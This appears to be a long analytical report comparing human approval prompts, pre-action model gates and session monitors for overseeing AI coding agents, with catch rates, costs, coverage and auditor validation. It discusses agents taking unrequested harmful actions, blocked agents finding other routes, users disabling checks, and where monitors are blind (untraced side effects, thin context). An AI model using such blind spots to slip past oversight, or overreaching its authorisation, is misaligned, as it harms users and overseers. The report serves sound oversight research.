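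The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%) and auto mode blocked 937 (89.0%). Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that the tester approved, while testers refused six that auto mode allowed. These four counts are enough to rebuild the full table:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
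| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The table shows that if either the tester or the model could stop a command, together they would have stopped 943, six more than the model alone. That would raise the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%, but a person would still have to answer every prompt.

The testers' low catch rate explains most of this, but they also did worse on the commands that auto mode missed. They refused six of those 116, or 5% (95% interval roughly 2% to 11%), compared with the 16 or so expected from their overall rate. They refused 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked. If the testers' answers were independent, a gap this wide would arise by chance less than one time in 100.

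The human and automated reviewers did not fail independently. Some commands probably look less alarming to both. Anthropic's announcement doesn't list the commands, so readers can't tell whether a few common ones account for most of the misses.

This matters to anyone who estimates the safety of two checks by multiplying their miss rates. The error would be small here, since multiplication predicts that 9.5% of the commands get past both checks and 10.4% did. It could be large with two good reviewers. If each misses 10% of bad actions, multiplication predicts that 1% get past both, but if the second reviewer misses half of what the first missed, 5% do.

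The result also depends on whether the model or a person makes the final decision. Suppose auto mode had referred the 937 commands to the testers instead of blocking them, and the testers had answered as they did. They would have approved 800, so the combination would have stopped only 137 commands, or 13.0%, slightly fewer than the testers stopped without any model. People might look harder at a request that a model has already flagged, but when a model only refers cases to people, its catch rate can't be taken as the catch rate of the two together.

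Auto mode's catch rate stayed flat regardless of session length, while the testers' fell from about 17% to about 5% as sessions went on. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people at different points in a session, and the drop may not be due to fatigue. Testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start.

### How much the test conditions explain

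Anthropic ran the experiment on its own product. Hiding the purpose from the testers and having a vendor record their answers guards against some bias, but Anthropic still set the conditions. Willison (2026), on his software blog, accepts that auto mode is better than constant approval requests but points out that it would have let through 11% of the harmful actions. The chart he reproduces from the announcement calls the participants "paid developers", whereas Anthropic's text calls them professional testers, so it isn't clear how many write code for a living.

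The testers' own projects were not at risk. Salerno and colleagues found that practitioners adjust their scrutiny to factors including the importance of the task and the consequences of the action. Approving a destructive command may even be reasonable in a disposable test environment, and an engineer whose own files were at stake would probably refuse more often. But people often take more care when they know someone is evaluating them, so being tested may also have made the testers more cautious.

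The choice of commands probably helped the model more. A dangerous command dropped into an unrelated coding task conflicts with the user's request, and auto mode is built to detect such conflicts. The testers knew nothing relevant that the model didn't, but real users often do. For example, a user who asks an agent to clear old branches knows which branches they meant, while the gate has to infer it. When Ji and colleagues gave auto mode deliberately ambiguous requests, it missed 81% of the unauthorised actions. Anthropic's experiment had no such cases, so it doesn't show that the gate would do better than the user on them.

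Anthropic also doesn't report the testers' false-alarm rate, the share of harmless commands they refused. Someone who refused one in seven prompts at random would have caught about 14% of the dangerous commands too. Claude Code's users refuse only 3% of prompts in ordinary work, so if the testers were similar, they could distinguish dangerous commands from safe ones to some extent. But without the false-alarm rate, we can't tell whether the testers failed to recognise danger or rarely refused anything. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands auto mode would have blocked in these sessions either.

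Even so, these weaknesses are unlikely to explain a gap of 75 percentage points. If engineers working on their own projects caught four times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would catch 54%, and auto mode would still be well ahead on commands this plain.

### Flagged sessions from real work

Anthropic also compared the two modes on its customers' work, where users did have something to lose. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded the severity of any harm in each session from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a production database 7, and leaking a company's entire source code 10. A second scale measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

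At severity 7 or above, 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the flagged auto-mode sessions. Manual sessions also had the higher rate at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on what the pipeline flags. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, 63 of which did serious harm, so the two modes were equally safe. If the pipeline flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto-mode sessions, including all 63 harmful ones in each mode, the shares would still be 6.3% and 2.4%. The pipeline might flag more harmless auto-mode sessions because they run longer, or because it flags sessions in which the gate blocked an attempt. Anthropic doesn't report the number of flagged sessions or the total number of sessions in each mode, so readers can't rule this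 out or calculate how uncertain the percentages are.

Users had also chosen their mode, since auto mode did not become the default until August. Users who follow Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes production changes themselves do their riskiest work in manual sessions, which would raise the manual figure even if they read every prompt carefully. Users of the two modes may also differ in skill. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted their agents more often. If the same is true of auto mode, its sessions had more experienced and more active supervisors than manual sessions did.

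The grading model had to judge whether the user had asked for an action, which is the same kind of judgement that auto mode makes. Auto mode's known weakness is accepting thin evidence of permission. If the grading model shares that weakness, it would tend to classify as authorized the same actions that auto mode wrongly allowed, and the 2.4% would be too low. Anthropic doesn't report having people check the grades.

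People also don't read every action in a manual session, because saved allow-rules let many commands run without a prompt. Auto mode suspends the broadest of those rules. Some of the harm in manual sessions may therefore come from actions that nobody was asked about. This makes the comparison more realistic for an organisation choosing a default, since its users will save such rules too, but less useful as evidence of how well people read prompts.

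The production figures and the experiment both indicate that the same mode is safer. But the production figures can't establish how much safer it is, so "more than twice as often" is not a measured effect of the gate.

### When the model asks and the person says yes

Yan recruited US residents from outside the software industry and paid them $10 each to supervise a simulated assistant for about 11 minutes. Over a simulated day, the assistant took 18 actions while sorting the inbox and calendar, getting the user to the airport and finishing the trip plans. Eleven actions were necessary for those tasks. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, reading recent bank transactions or permanently deleting an old timesheet.

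After exclusions, 113 people remained in three groups. People in the first group approved or denied every action themselves. In the second, a model reviewed each action first and could allow it or escalate it to the participant, but could not block it. Yan had generated the model's decisions beforehand with Claude Sonnet 5, so they were the same for everyone in the group. People in the third group set their own rules before the day began, choosing whether the assistant could act, had to ask or must never act in each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

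| | Person decides every action | Model first, then person | Person's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreach actions that reached a prompt | 238 of 238 | 308 of 308 | 199 of 245 |
| Share of those that people approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| All overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |

The model escalated all seven overreach actions and three of the 11 necessary ones: moving a promotional email to the trash, booking the ride to the airport and deleting a duplicate itinerary. If it had been able to block actions and had blocked all ten, no overreach would have gone ahead, but the ride would not have been booked. Escalation left the decision to people, who approved 142 of the 308 overreach actions (46%). Under their review, 96.9% of the necessary actions went ahead.

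The prompts may partly explain this result, because they described each action in the same words as in the first group and did not give the model's reason for escalating. Participants could not tell whether the model had stopped at the lounge pass because nobody had asked for it or because it cost money, as with the ride. They might have answered differently if the prompt had told them they did not ask for the pass, though Yan did not test this.

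The difference between 59.6% and 53.9% doesn't show that people decide better without a model. Yan compared the third group with each of the first two but didn't test those two against each other. In the comparisons Yan did make, the 95% intervals extend 11 to 12 percentage points either way, so a gap of 5.7 points between groups of similar size could easily be chance. The gap could only have come from people's answers, because the model let no overreach through. The eight prompts it removed, out of 18, were all for necessary actions.

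Writing rules in advance worked worst. Of the 140 rules, 114 (81.4%) were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 let the assistant act. A "never" rule for private information would have blocked no legitimate actions, since every action in that category during the day was overreach, but 23 of the 35 participants still chose "ask". The "ask" rules sent 199 overreach actions back to a prompt, and people approved 133 of them.

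Only people who had not chosen "never" saw those prompts, so they may have been more permissive to begin with. That can't be the whole explanation, because 60% of all overreach went ahead in this group, including actions the rules settled by themselves, compared with 40% in the first. After adjustment, the rules group blocked 20.1 percentage points less than the first group, with an interval from 8.1 to 32.1. The 14.5-point difference from the second group was no longer reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

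Part of the rules group joined later, when recruitment was no longer random, but among the participants Yan had assigned at random, the gap between this group and the first was 25 points. People in all three groups reported a strong sense of control, so an organisation can't use its users' confidence in their own rules as evidence that the rules block any actions.

### Why human catch rates differ so much

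People stopped 13.6% of the bad actions in Anthropic's experiment. In Yan's study, the group that made every decision stopped 59.6%. The consent-ledger study by Hossain and colleagues found rates both above and below Yan's.

| | Share of requests that were bad | What the prompt showed | Requests per person | Bad requests refused | Acceptable requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One per session | A command | Varied, over 50 for some | 13.6% | Not published |
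| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 50% | A short description | 12 | 45.0% | 8.3% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ledger | 50% | The restriction, the history and the consequence | 12 | 75.8% | 14.2% |
| Yan, person decides every action | 39% | A plain sentence with the amount, data or recipient | 18 | 59.6% | 5.9% |

The share of bad cases is the most likely reason for Anthropic's low figure. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, report that making targets rarer was enough to raise people's miss rate in image searches from 10% to 30–40% or more. People could still tell targets from other items about as well, but they wanted more evidence before reporting one, and they usually raised fewer false alarms. Radiologists and airport screeners show a similar pattern to novices.

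Signal detection theory, the usual model for such decisions, can show how far a stricter threshold might lower a catch rate. It assumes that every request arouses some degree of suspicion in the person reviewing it, and that the person refuses any request that arouses more than a threshold amount. Suspicion follows one bell curve for acceptable requests and another for bad ones, which sits a fixed distance *d′* higher. This distance is *d′* = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate), where *z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. For the conventional prompt in the study by Hossain and colleagues, this gives −0.13 + 1.38, or about 1.26.

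If *d′* stays the same but the threshold rises, so that the person refuses only 3% of acceptable requests, as a typical Claude Code user might, they catch 27% of the bad ones. At 1%, they catch 14%, almost exactly Anthropic's figure. The match is partly luck, since the commands and the people were different. But the calculation shows that reluctance to refuse could account for the whole gap between 45.0% and 13.6%, even if the testers were just as able to recognise a bad request.

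Experimental evidence also suggests that expectations drive the change. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) studied people who label images of blood cells on a crowdsourcing platform. One in five of the images to be labelled showed a cancerous cell. People also labelled feedback images, mixed in with the rest, and learned afterwards whether they had been right. When half of the feedback images showed cancerous cells instead of a fifth, people missed fewer of the cancerous cells in the other images.

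Epping and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which only one cell in ten was cancerous. Individuals missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average, and a majority vote of seven people missed more. A majority vote improves on individuals only when each is right more than half the time. If three independent reviewers each caught dangerous commands at the rate Anthropic's testers did, a majority vote would catch about 5% of those commands. If one refusal were enough to stop a command, they would catch about 35%.

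Rarity may not have as strong an effect at a permission prompt. In several of the experiments that Caruso and colleagues describe, the effect appeared only when people learned after each case whether they had been right. A user of a coding agent gets uneven feedback, because a harmless command visibly works while the harm from a bad one may surface much later.

Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session caught it only about 17% of the time, far below the rates in the other two studies. Longer sessions can lower the catch rate further, as in the drop from 17% to 5%, but some other difference between the studies had already made it low.

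The evidence on wording is firmer because Hossain and colleagues changed only the prompt, which raised the catch rate by 31 percentage points. Yan's participants read sentences that anyone can judge, such as "Buy a $25 airport lounge pass", while Anthropic's testers had to recognise the danger in a command.

The catch rate depends on the kind of fault, even within one study. In Yan's first group, 30 of 34 people let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, but only seven let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. Without the airport call, the group's catch rate would be 68% instead of 60%. Yan labelled the call overreach because the task did not require it, but a user who is asked and agrees has arguably authorised it, so approving it may not have been a mistake.

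But people hadn't always wanted the actions they approved. In the rules group, people were asked about 56 overreach actions of kinds they had earlier said the assistant should never take by itself, and they approved 24. The approvals that lower Yan's catch rate therefore come both from people who overlooked a problem and from people who welcomed the help or changed their minds. Someone who approved one of Anthropic's dangerous commands is much less likely to have wanted it to run.

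Of these figures, Anthropic's is the closest match to use when planning for a developer who answers prompts all day in a coding tool, because bad requests are rare, the prompts show commands and the sessions are long. It is probably too low for people working on their own systems. But the higher figures come from short sessions in which at least a third of the requests were bad, and an organisation that relies on them would be assuming that reviewers stay more suspicious than they do in ordinary work.

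## What review costs and how much of the work it covers

Human review costs money because developers spend time answering prompts while agents wait for the answers. Review by a model is usually faster and cheaper, but it may still cover only a small part of the work.

### Pricing 720 reviews

In April 2026, Trębacz and colleagues published a snapshot of Codex's actions inside OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and went ahead without review. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. These figures are illustrative, because the proportions depend on the work and on the sandbox's settings.

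If people had answered the 720 requests, the time they took would have depended on what the prompts showed. In Yan's study, participants who decided every action spent an average of 142.1 seconds on 18 short prompts, or about 8 seconds each. Hossain and colleagues' consent ledger also shows the earlier steps, and the median decision with it took 33.2 seconds.

The table assumes that people's time costs $100 an hour. It also assumes that the model reads 10,000 tokens (the word fragments developers charge for) and writes 300 per review, at $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written. A buyer should replace these token prices with the current list prices of the model they would use.

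| Reviewer | Each review | All 720 reviews | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, short prompt | 7.9 s | 1.6 hours | $160 |
| Person, consent ledger | 33.2 s | 6.6 hours | $660 |
| Model | 10,000 tokens read, 300 written | 7.2 million read, 0.2 million written | $25 |

The human figures are probably too low. The ledger's time is a median, and a few slow decisions would pull the average above it. Participants in both studies also had nothing else to do, whereas an engineer has to interrupt other work to review.

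The model's cost depends mostly on how much it reads. According to *Claude Code Auto Mode*, a page on a personal website, each check sends the classifier part of the conversation along with the proposed action. If every check read 100,000 tokens, the 720 reviews would cost about $220, more than a person answering short prompts would cost. Developers have ways to reduce this cost. OpenAI gives Codex's reviewer a compact version of the conversation. In Anthropic's two-stage gate, the first stage writes a single token, and the second reuses nearly all the text the first has already processed.

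The buyer may not have to pay for these tokens. In August 2026, Anthropic stopped charging Claude Code users for the classifier on four subscription plans, and *Claude Code Auto Mode* reports that the charge ended for business and cloud customers in September. It is less clear whether Codex customers pay for review. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *What triggers codex-auto-review, why is its usage so high*, a customer with 12,092 turns in a month reported that the reviewer accounted for far more of them than the models the team had chosen, and asked whether these turns counted against paid usage. It would help to know the answer before turning the feature on for a whole company.

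The sandbox saves more time and money than the choice of reviewer does. Without it, all 10,000 actions would need a decision, which would take people 22 hours with short prompts or 92 hours with the ledger, and would cost about $345 with the model. OpenAI therefore advises customers whose reviewer gets too many routine requests to adjust the sandbox first. They can add the specific folders the agent needs, or allow a precise command such as `cargo test`, which runs a project's tests. Allowing every command that starts with `python` would also reduce the number of reviews, but it would let through many of the commands that most need review.

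Screening by a model reduces the number of prompts more than it reduces the time people spend on them. In Yan's study, the model removed eight of the 18 prompts (44%), but average time fell only 16%, from 142.1 to 120.0 seconds. The time per prompt rose from 8 to 12 seconds, perhaps because the model had removed the easy ones, though Yan did not test this difference.

### Waiting and interruptions

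After an agent asks for a decision, it waits until somebody answers, which can take much longer than making the decision. If an engineer takes two minutes on average to notice and answer a prompt, 720 prompts delay the agents by 24 hours in total. A model that takes 3.2 seconds per prompt, the median in the CAPER tests, would delay them by 38 minutes.

The engineer also loses time returning to the interrupted work. If that takes one more minute per prompt, 720 prompts take another 12 hours, nearly twice the time spent deciding with the ledger. Under Auto-review, only three requests reached the user, a 240-fold reduction. Trębacz and colleagues report a roughly 200-fold reduction across OpenAI's internal use. Vorwerck (2026) reports in *Running auto mode in production*, an article for Anthropic, that Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default.

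A single approval prompt can delay an agent for hours overnight. One of Nuro's agents ran from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and produced three finished sets of changes. A prompt at 10:20 p.m. would have stopped it until somebody came in the next morning.

### What rarity does to alarms

Someone may need to check each alarm, and most alarms are false when bad actions are rare. At the error rates Anthropic measured, a gate catches 83% of bad actions and wrongly blocks 0.4% of acceptable ones. If it rules on 10,000 actions and nearly all are acceptable, it will wrongly block about 40.

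| Bad actions among 10,000 | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 83 | 40 | 68% |
| 10 | 8.3 | 40 | 17% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 40 | 2% |

The number of false alarms hardly changes, because nearly all the actions are acceptable in every row. The general formula is

precision = (*b* × *c*) / (*b* × *c* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

where *b* is the base rate, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. Anthropic measured *c* and *f*, but the base rates in the table are assumptions. The calculation also assumes that the gate would catch the same share of bad actions in ordinary traffic as it did among Anthropic's 52 test cases.

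With these error rates, half the alarms are correct when about one action in 200 is bad. When bad actions are rarer than that, reducing false alarms raises precision much more than catching more bad actions does. With ten bad actions, a perfect catch rate would raise precision only from 17% to 20%, while halving the false-alarm rate would raise it to 29%.

How much work low precision creates depends on whether an agent or a person handles the alarms. When Claude Code's gate wrongly blocks an action, the agent usually finds another way, so 40 false alarms lead to roughly 40 extra attempts. If a security team spent ten minutes on each alarm, it would spend about an hour for each bad action caught in the middle row, and more than eight hours in the bottom row. OpenAI has a model review every proposed code change inside the company and chose high-signal settings for it, which seems sensible because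 engineers have to read its comments.

### Three kinds of coverage

So far, coverage has meant the share of an agent's actions that a reviewer sees, which we can call action coverage. It was 7.2% in the OpenAI snapshot. Trębacz and colleagues also give an "effective approval rate" of 99.93% across all actions, which counts every action in the sandbox as approved even though nobody reviewed them.

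Context coverage is the share of the relevant background that the reviewer receives with each action, including the user's request, the earlier steps and the contents of any files involved. Trace coverage is the share of an action's consequences that leave any trace in the record. A reviewer can have excellent action coverage but poor context and trace coverage.

Participants in the consent-ledger study decided on every request, so action coverage was 100%. They still approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests with the conventional prompt and 32.5% with the full log, which gave them more context. Automated reviewers also benefit from context. When Anthropic gave its gate more context after Apollo Research's tests, the miss rate on the constructed attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

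Yan's program, by contrast, labels every tool an agent can use by its likely consequences, such as spending or deleting, so that a user's rules can apply to all of them. But it reads only the tool's name, description and input format, not what the agent asks the tool to do. When Yan simulated a ban on each kind of action, the program failed to stop 14% of the tools that the ban should have covered and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Referring doubtful tools to a person cut the misses to 11% but raised unnecessary prompts or blocks to 7%.

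Trace coverage is easy to overlook because a record doesn't show what it leaves out. Suppose an agent runs a set of tests that also empties a shared database. The log contains the command and a message that all tests passed, but nothing about the database. A monitor could read every line of that log and find nothing to flag.

Hossain and colleagues designed their tracking program to avoid losing real connections between files. When an agent makes a new file from several others, the program treats the new file as descended from all of them, whether or not anything was copied from each. As a result, it can connect a file to sensitive data the file doesn't contain. The researchers make no guarantee about side effects that the recorder doesn't observe.

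The share of bad actions a monitor can catch is the product of these three shares. Suppose agents take 1,000 bad actions and a monitor reads 99.9% of the activity, as OpenAI reports for its internal coding agents. The activity it reads would include 999 of the bad actions. If 80% of those leave a trace in the log, 799 remain. If the log has enough context to recognise 70% of these as bad, 559 remain. A monitor with perfect judgement would then catch 56% of the bad actions, despite reading 99.9% of the activity. The 80% and 70% are invented, but an organisation can estimate its own figures by taking past incidents that came to light in other ways and checking whether the log contains a trace of each one and enough context to judge it.

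### How much people can review

When agents produce more work, organisations need more review, but the number of reviewers seldom grows as fast. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling merged pull requests (proposed code changes that the company accepts) per engineer. By April 2026, active developers were writing 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the 21.2 of early 2025.

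The company's total volume grew by a factor of 3.1, because it also had more developers writing code. The number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a human-written comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share with an automated review rose from 19% to 84%.

The next table converts these shares into numbers of pull requests, on the assumption that the higher human shares also held in early 2025.

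| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Reviewed by a person at all | 89 | 211 |
| Reviewed by no person | 11 | 99 |

The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, which suggests that they had little time for more. Their approvals without comment roughly doubled, and the number of changes that no person reviewed grew about ninefold.

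Yet the share of pull requests that the company merged fell only from 91% to 85%, and the share that undid earlier changes declined slightly. The author of an AI-written change was no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and his colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

The flat merge and revert rates are weak evidence that the review was still good. The merge rate reflects the reviewers' own decisions, so it would stay high if they approved everything. Developers revert a change only after somebody notices a fault, and people may notice fewer faults when fewer of them read the code. He et al. add that neither measure picks up undiscovered defects, outages or code that will be hard to maintain. The rates could have stayed flat because automated reviewers fully replaced the missing human attention, or because problems hadn't surfaced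 yet.

The company is also a favourable case, with no limits on tool use and many new projects. Its monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. At 44.3 pull requests per developer a month, $856 comes to about $19 per pull request, which would pay for about 12 minutes of a reviewer's time at $100 an hour.

Wider samples show the same pattern, though less clearly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use throughout the period, and the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for pull requests with signs of AI use. That gap vanished when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor. The clearest decline was among contributors the researchers call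 "fleet operators", whose rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%, or to 40% in repositories that were active throughout.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by agents in popular public projects and found no recorded review for 61.4% of them. A human may still have read some of these carefully, since a maintainer can accept a change without leaving a comment. Agents wrote 71.6% of the review comments.

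### What a wrong block costs

A reviewer that blocks acceptable work can cause an agent to abandon a task. With a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a run of 200 checked actions has a 55% chance of at least one wrong block, if the errors are independent. Anthropic notes that this would be a serious problem if every wrong block ended the session, so it lets the agent try another approach. Claude Code's limit of 20 blocks per session also leaves room for errors, since at that rate false alarms alone would take about 5,000 checked actions to reach it.

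Correlated errors are harder to handle than independent ones. If the gate denies an action the task needs, such as an upload to a server not listed as trusted, it will probably deny the next attempt too. Codex aborts the agent's turn after three denials in a row. An organisation can find such cases by looking for tasks that repeatedly end this way, then correct the list of trusted destinations.

The number of blocked actions doesn't show how many were blocked by mistake, so someone would have to read a sample of them to find out. Vorwerck reports that about 10% of one team's session transcripts at the software company Gusto included a denial, and calls this evidence that the classifier is useful without slowing legitimate tasks. But a classifier with a 0.4% false-alarm rate would produce a denial in about 10% of sessions even if every action were acceptable and each session had only 26 checked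 actions.

Users who find the checks too troublesome may turn them off, leaving their agents' work unreviewed. Trębacz and colleagues describe users who switch to Full Access, where the sandbox blocks nothing, and others who allow every command beginning with `python`. One person at OpenAI set a rule that always let the agent start another copy of Codex with its protections off. In mid-2026, the share of Claude Code's active command-line users with a hand-made rule allowing shell commands grew by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. Gusto adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers to bypass the checks altogether.

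A comparison of reviewers should account for users who turn review off. Suppose a strict gate catches 90% of the bad actions it reviews, but a quarter of users turn it off. If those users' agents account for a quarter of all bad actions, the gate stops 67.5% of the total. A more lenient gate that catches 80% would stop more if everyone left it on.

### The four arrangements compared

Reviewing after the session takes a different amount of time and money because the reviewer reads each session once, including the sandboxed actions. The sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied averaged about 70 tool calls, so 10,000 actions would make about 143 sessions. People took about 4 minutes to judge an answer in the third Magentic-UI study and 10.8 minutes to find and fix a silent defect. At those speeds, reviewing all 143 sessions would take between 9.5 and 26 hours. A model that read 100,000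 tokens and wrote 1,000 for each session would cost about $45 at the prices assumed earlier, compared with $345 for checking all 10,000 actions individually.

| | Cost for the 10,000 actions | Delay | Action coverage | Context coverage | Trace coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human approval | $160 to $660 for 720 prompts | The agent waits for an answer: 24 hours in all at two minutes each | 7.2%, less with saved rules | Often only the command, plus what the user remembers | None yet: the person has to predict the effects |
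| Person reads afterwards | $950 to $2,600 for every session, less for a sample | None for the agent, but harm stands until someone reads the record | All actions in the sessions read | The whole record and the reader's own knowledge | What the log contains, plus files and websites the reader checks |
| Pre-action gate | About $25 for 720 checks | Seconds per check: 38 minutes in all at 3.2 seconds each | 7.2% in the Codex example; Claude Code's gate skips file reads and most project edits | The user's messages and the tool calls; in Codex, also relevant results | None yet, unless the gate first runs the command in isolation |
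| Model reads whole sessions | About $45 | None for the agent unless the monitor can pause it; harm stands until an alarm | Nearly all, if every session is connected | The whole record, with the agent's reasoning where available | Only what the log contains |

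## Checking the automated auditor

An automated auditor makes mistakes, so someone has to check it too. If another model does the checking, that model also needs to be checked. To avoid an endless series of checks, an organisation has to compare the auditor's verdicts with evidence that doesn't depend on the auditor's judgement. It can label a sample of sessions by hand, plant known bad cases, inspect the systems the agent worked on, or run a second auditor that works differently and look at where the two disagree.

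An automated auditor that flags no problems may be missing them. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied their company's agent, which takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. The automated check for failed conversations flagged none of 100 test conversations, but a person who read them confirmed 23 defects.

The checking model had often noticed such problems, and noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations. Of these notes, 114 concerned the order confirmation or the contents of the cart, and the model scored 113 of those under "brand voice" because its scoring form had no category for them. Even with a suitable category, the notes could not have raised an alarm, because the check failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no answer or broke a fixed rule. An organisation therefore has to test the whole process, from the model's judgement to an alarm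 that somebody receives.

### Labelling a sample by hand

Suppose a session monitor reads 10,000 sessions and flags 100. Staff check all 100 and find that 60 were bad, so precision is 60%. Either of these monitors could have produced that result:

| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Bad sessions flagged | 60 | 60 |
| Acceptable sessions flagged | 40 | 40 |
| Bad sessions passed | 10 | 200 |
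| Catch rate | 86% | 23% |

Staff who read only the flagged sessions can't tell which monitor they have, because the two differ only in the 9,900 unflagged sessions.

Suppose staff also read 300 of those 9,900 sessions, chosen at random, and find six bad ones. That is 2%, which suggests about 198 bad sessions among the 9,900 and a catch rate of 60 in 258, or 23%. With only six cases, the 95% interval for the catch rate runs from about 12% to 40%. If staff pooled all the sessions they had read, they would count 60 catches among 66 bad sessions and report 91%, which is wrong because each unflagged session they read represents 33 unflagged sessions.

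Even if staff found no bad sessions among the 300, the auditor could still have missed many. When a random sample of *n* cases contains no faults, the true rate could be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. Here that is 1%, or 99 missed sessions, so the catch rate could be as low as 38%. Staff would have to read about 3,000 sessions without finding a bad one to show that the catch rate is at least 86%.

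Human reviewers can use their time better by reading a larger share of the risky sessions, such as those with transfers to outside addresses. But they must record each session's chance of selection so that they can weight the results. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) recommends random samples with known probabilities. The procedure below draws mainly on the guide by Dubois and colleagues.

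1. Draw sessions at random from those the auditor flagged and those it passed. Include every label it can give, and some borderline cases.
2. Have people label the sessions without seeing the auditor's verdicts. One careful person may be enough for a question of fact, such as whether a file reached a public site. Whether the user's request covered the transfer is a matter of judgement, so several people should label it.
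3. Measure how well the labellers agree before they discuss their differences. Then settle the disputed cases and correct any unclear definitions.
4. Estimate the catch rate and the false-alarm rate separately, with weights for how the sessions were drawn.
5. Repeat this whenever the auditor's model or instructions change.

A new working agent also requires a new sample, even if the auditor stays the same. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* points out that an auditor's error rates can depend on the trajectories it reads, so error rates measured on one agent do not generally apply to another.

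Step 3 needs a measure that corrects for chance agreement, because two people who call nearly everything acceptable will agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa is (*observed agreement* − *chance agreement*) / (1 − *chance agreement*). Two people labelled 80 of the coffee conversations for Zhang and colleagues and agreed on 72, or 90%. Given how often they reported defects, they would have agreed on 74.2% by chance. Kappa was therefore 0.158 / 0.258, or 0.61, with a 95% interval from 0.33 to 0.83.

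One reviewer reported defects in 15 conversations and the other in nine, including eight that both reported. In seven of the eight disagreements, one reviewer had found a real defect that the other had missed. Labels from a single reviewer can therefore make an auditor look better than it is, because a defect that both the reviewer and the auditor miss counts as a correct pass.

Disagreement among people can also explain some of an auditor's apparent errors. *ScopeBench* (2026), a test of whether agents stay within the limits of an assignment, compared its auditor with five human labellers on 100 trajectories. The auditor flagged nine of the 26 trajectories that most labellers considered acceptable, a false-alarm rate of 35%. But in eight of those nine cases, one or two labellers had also flagged the trajectory. On the 68 trajectories where all five labellers agreed, the auditor differed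 from them only once.

It therefore helps to report error rates separately for clear and disputed cases. If most false alarms are on disputed cases, the organisation may need a clearer rule about what agents are allowed to do rather than a better auditor.

Dubois and colleagues say that how many cases to label is still an open question. They validated their refusal scanner on 400 samples, and it labelled 99.0% of them correctly. A single researcher labelled the samples by hand, because refusals are fairly easy to recognise. An organisation that checks for overreach should expect more disputes and will need more labels.

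### Correcting an alarm rate

Once an organisation knows both error rates, it can estimate how many sessions were really bad from the number of alarms. Some alarms come from bad sessions and some from acceptable ones, so the alarm rate *a* is

*a* = *b* × *c* + (1 − *b*) × *f*

where *b*, *c* and *f* are the base, catch and false-alarm rates, as before. Solving for the base rate gives

*b* = (*a* − *f*) / (*c* − *f*)

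Epidemiologists have long used this correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, for imperfect medical tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to models that grade the output of other models.

Suppose a monitor flags 300 of 10,000 sessions. On labelled cases, it caught 80 of 100 bad sessions and wrongly flagged 10 of 1,000 acceptable ones. The estimated base rate of bad sessions is (0.03 − 0.01) / (0.80 − 0.01), or 2.5%, which is about 253 sessions. About 200 of the 300 flags would then be correct, and the monitor would have missed about 50 bad sessions.

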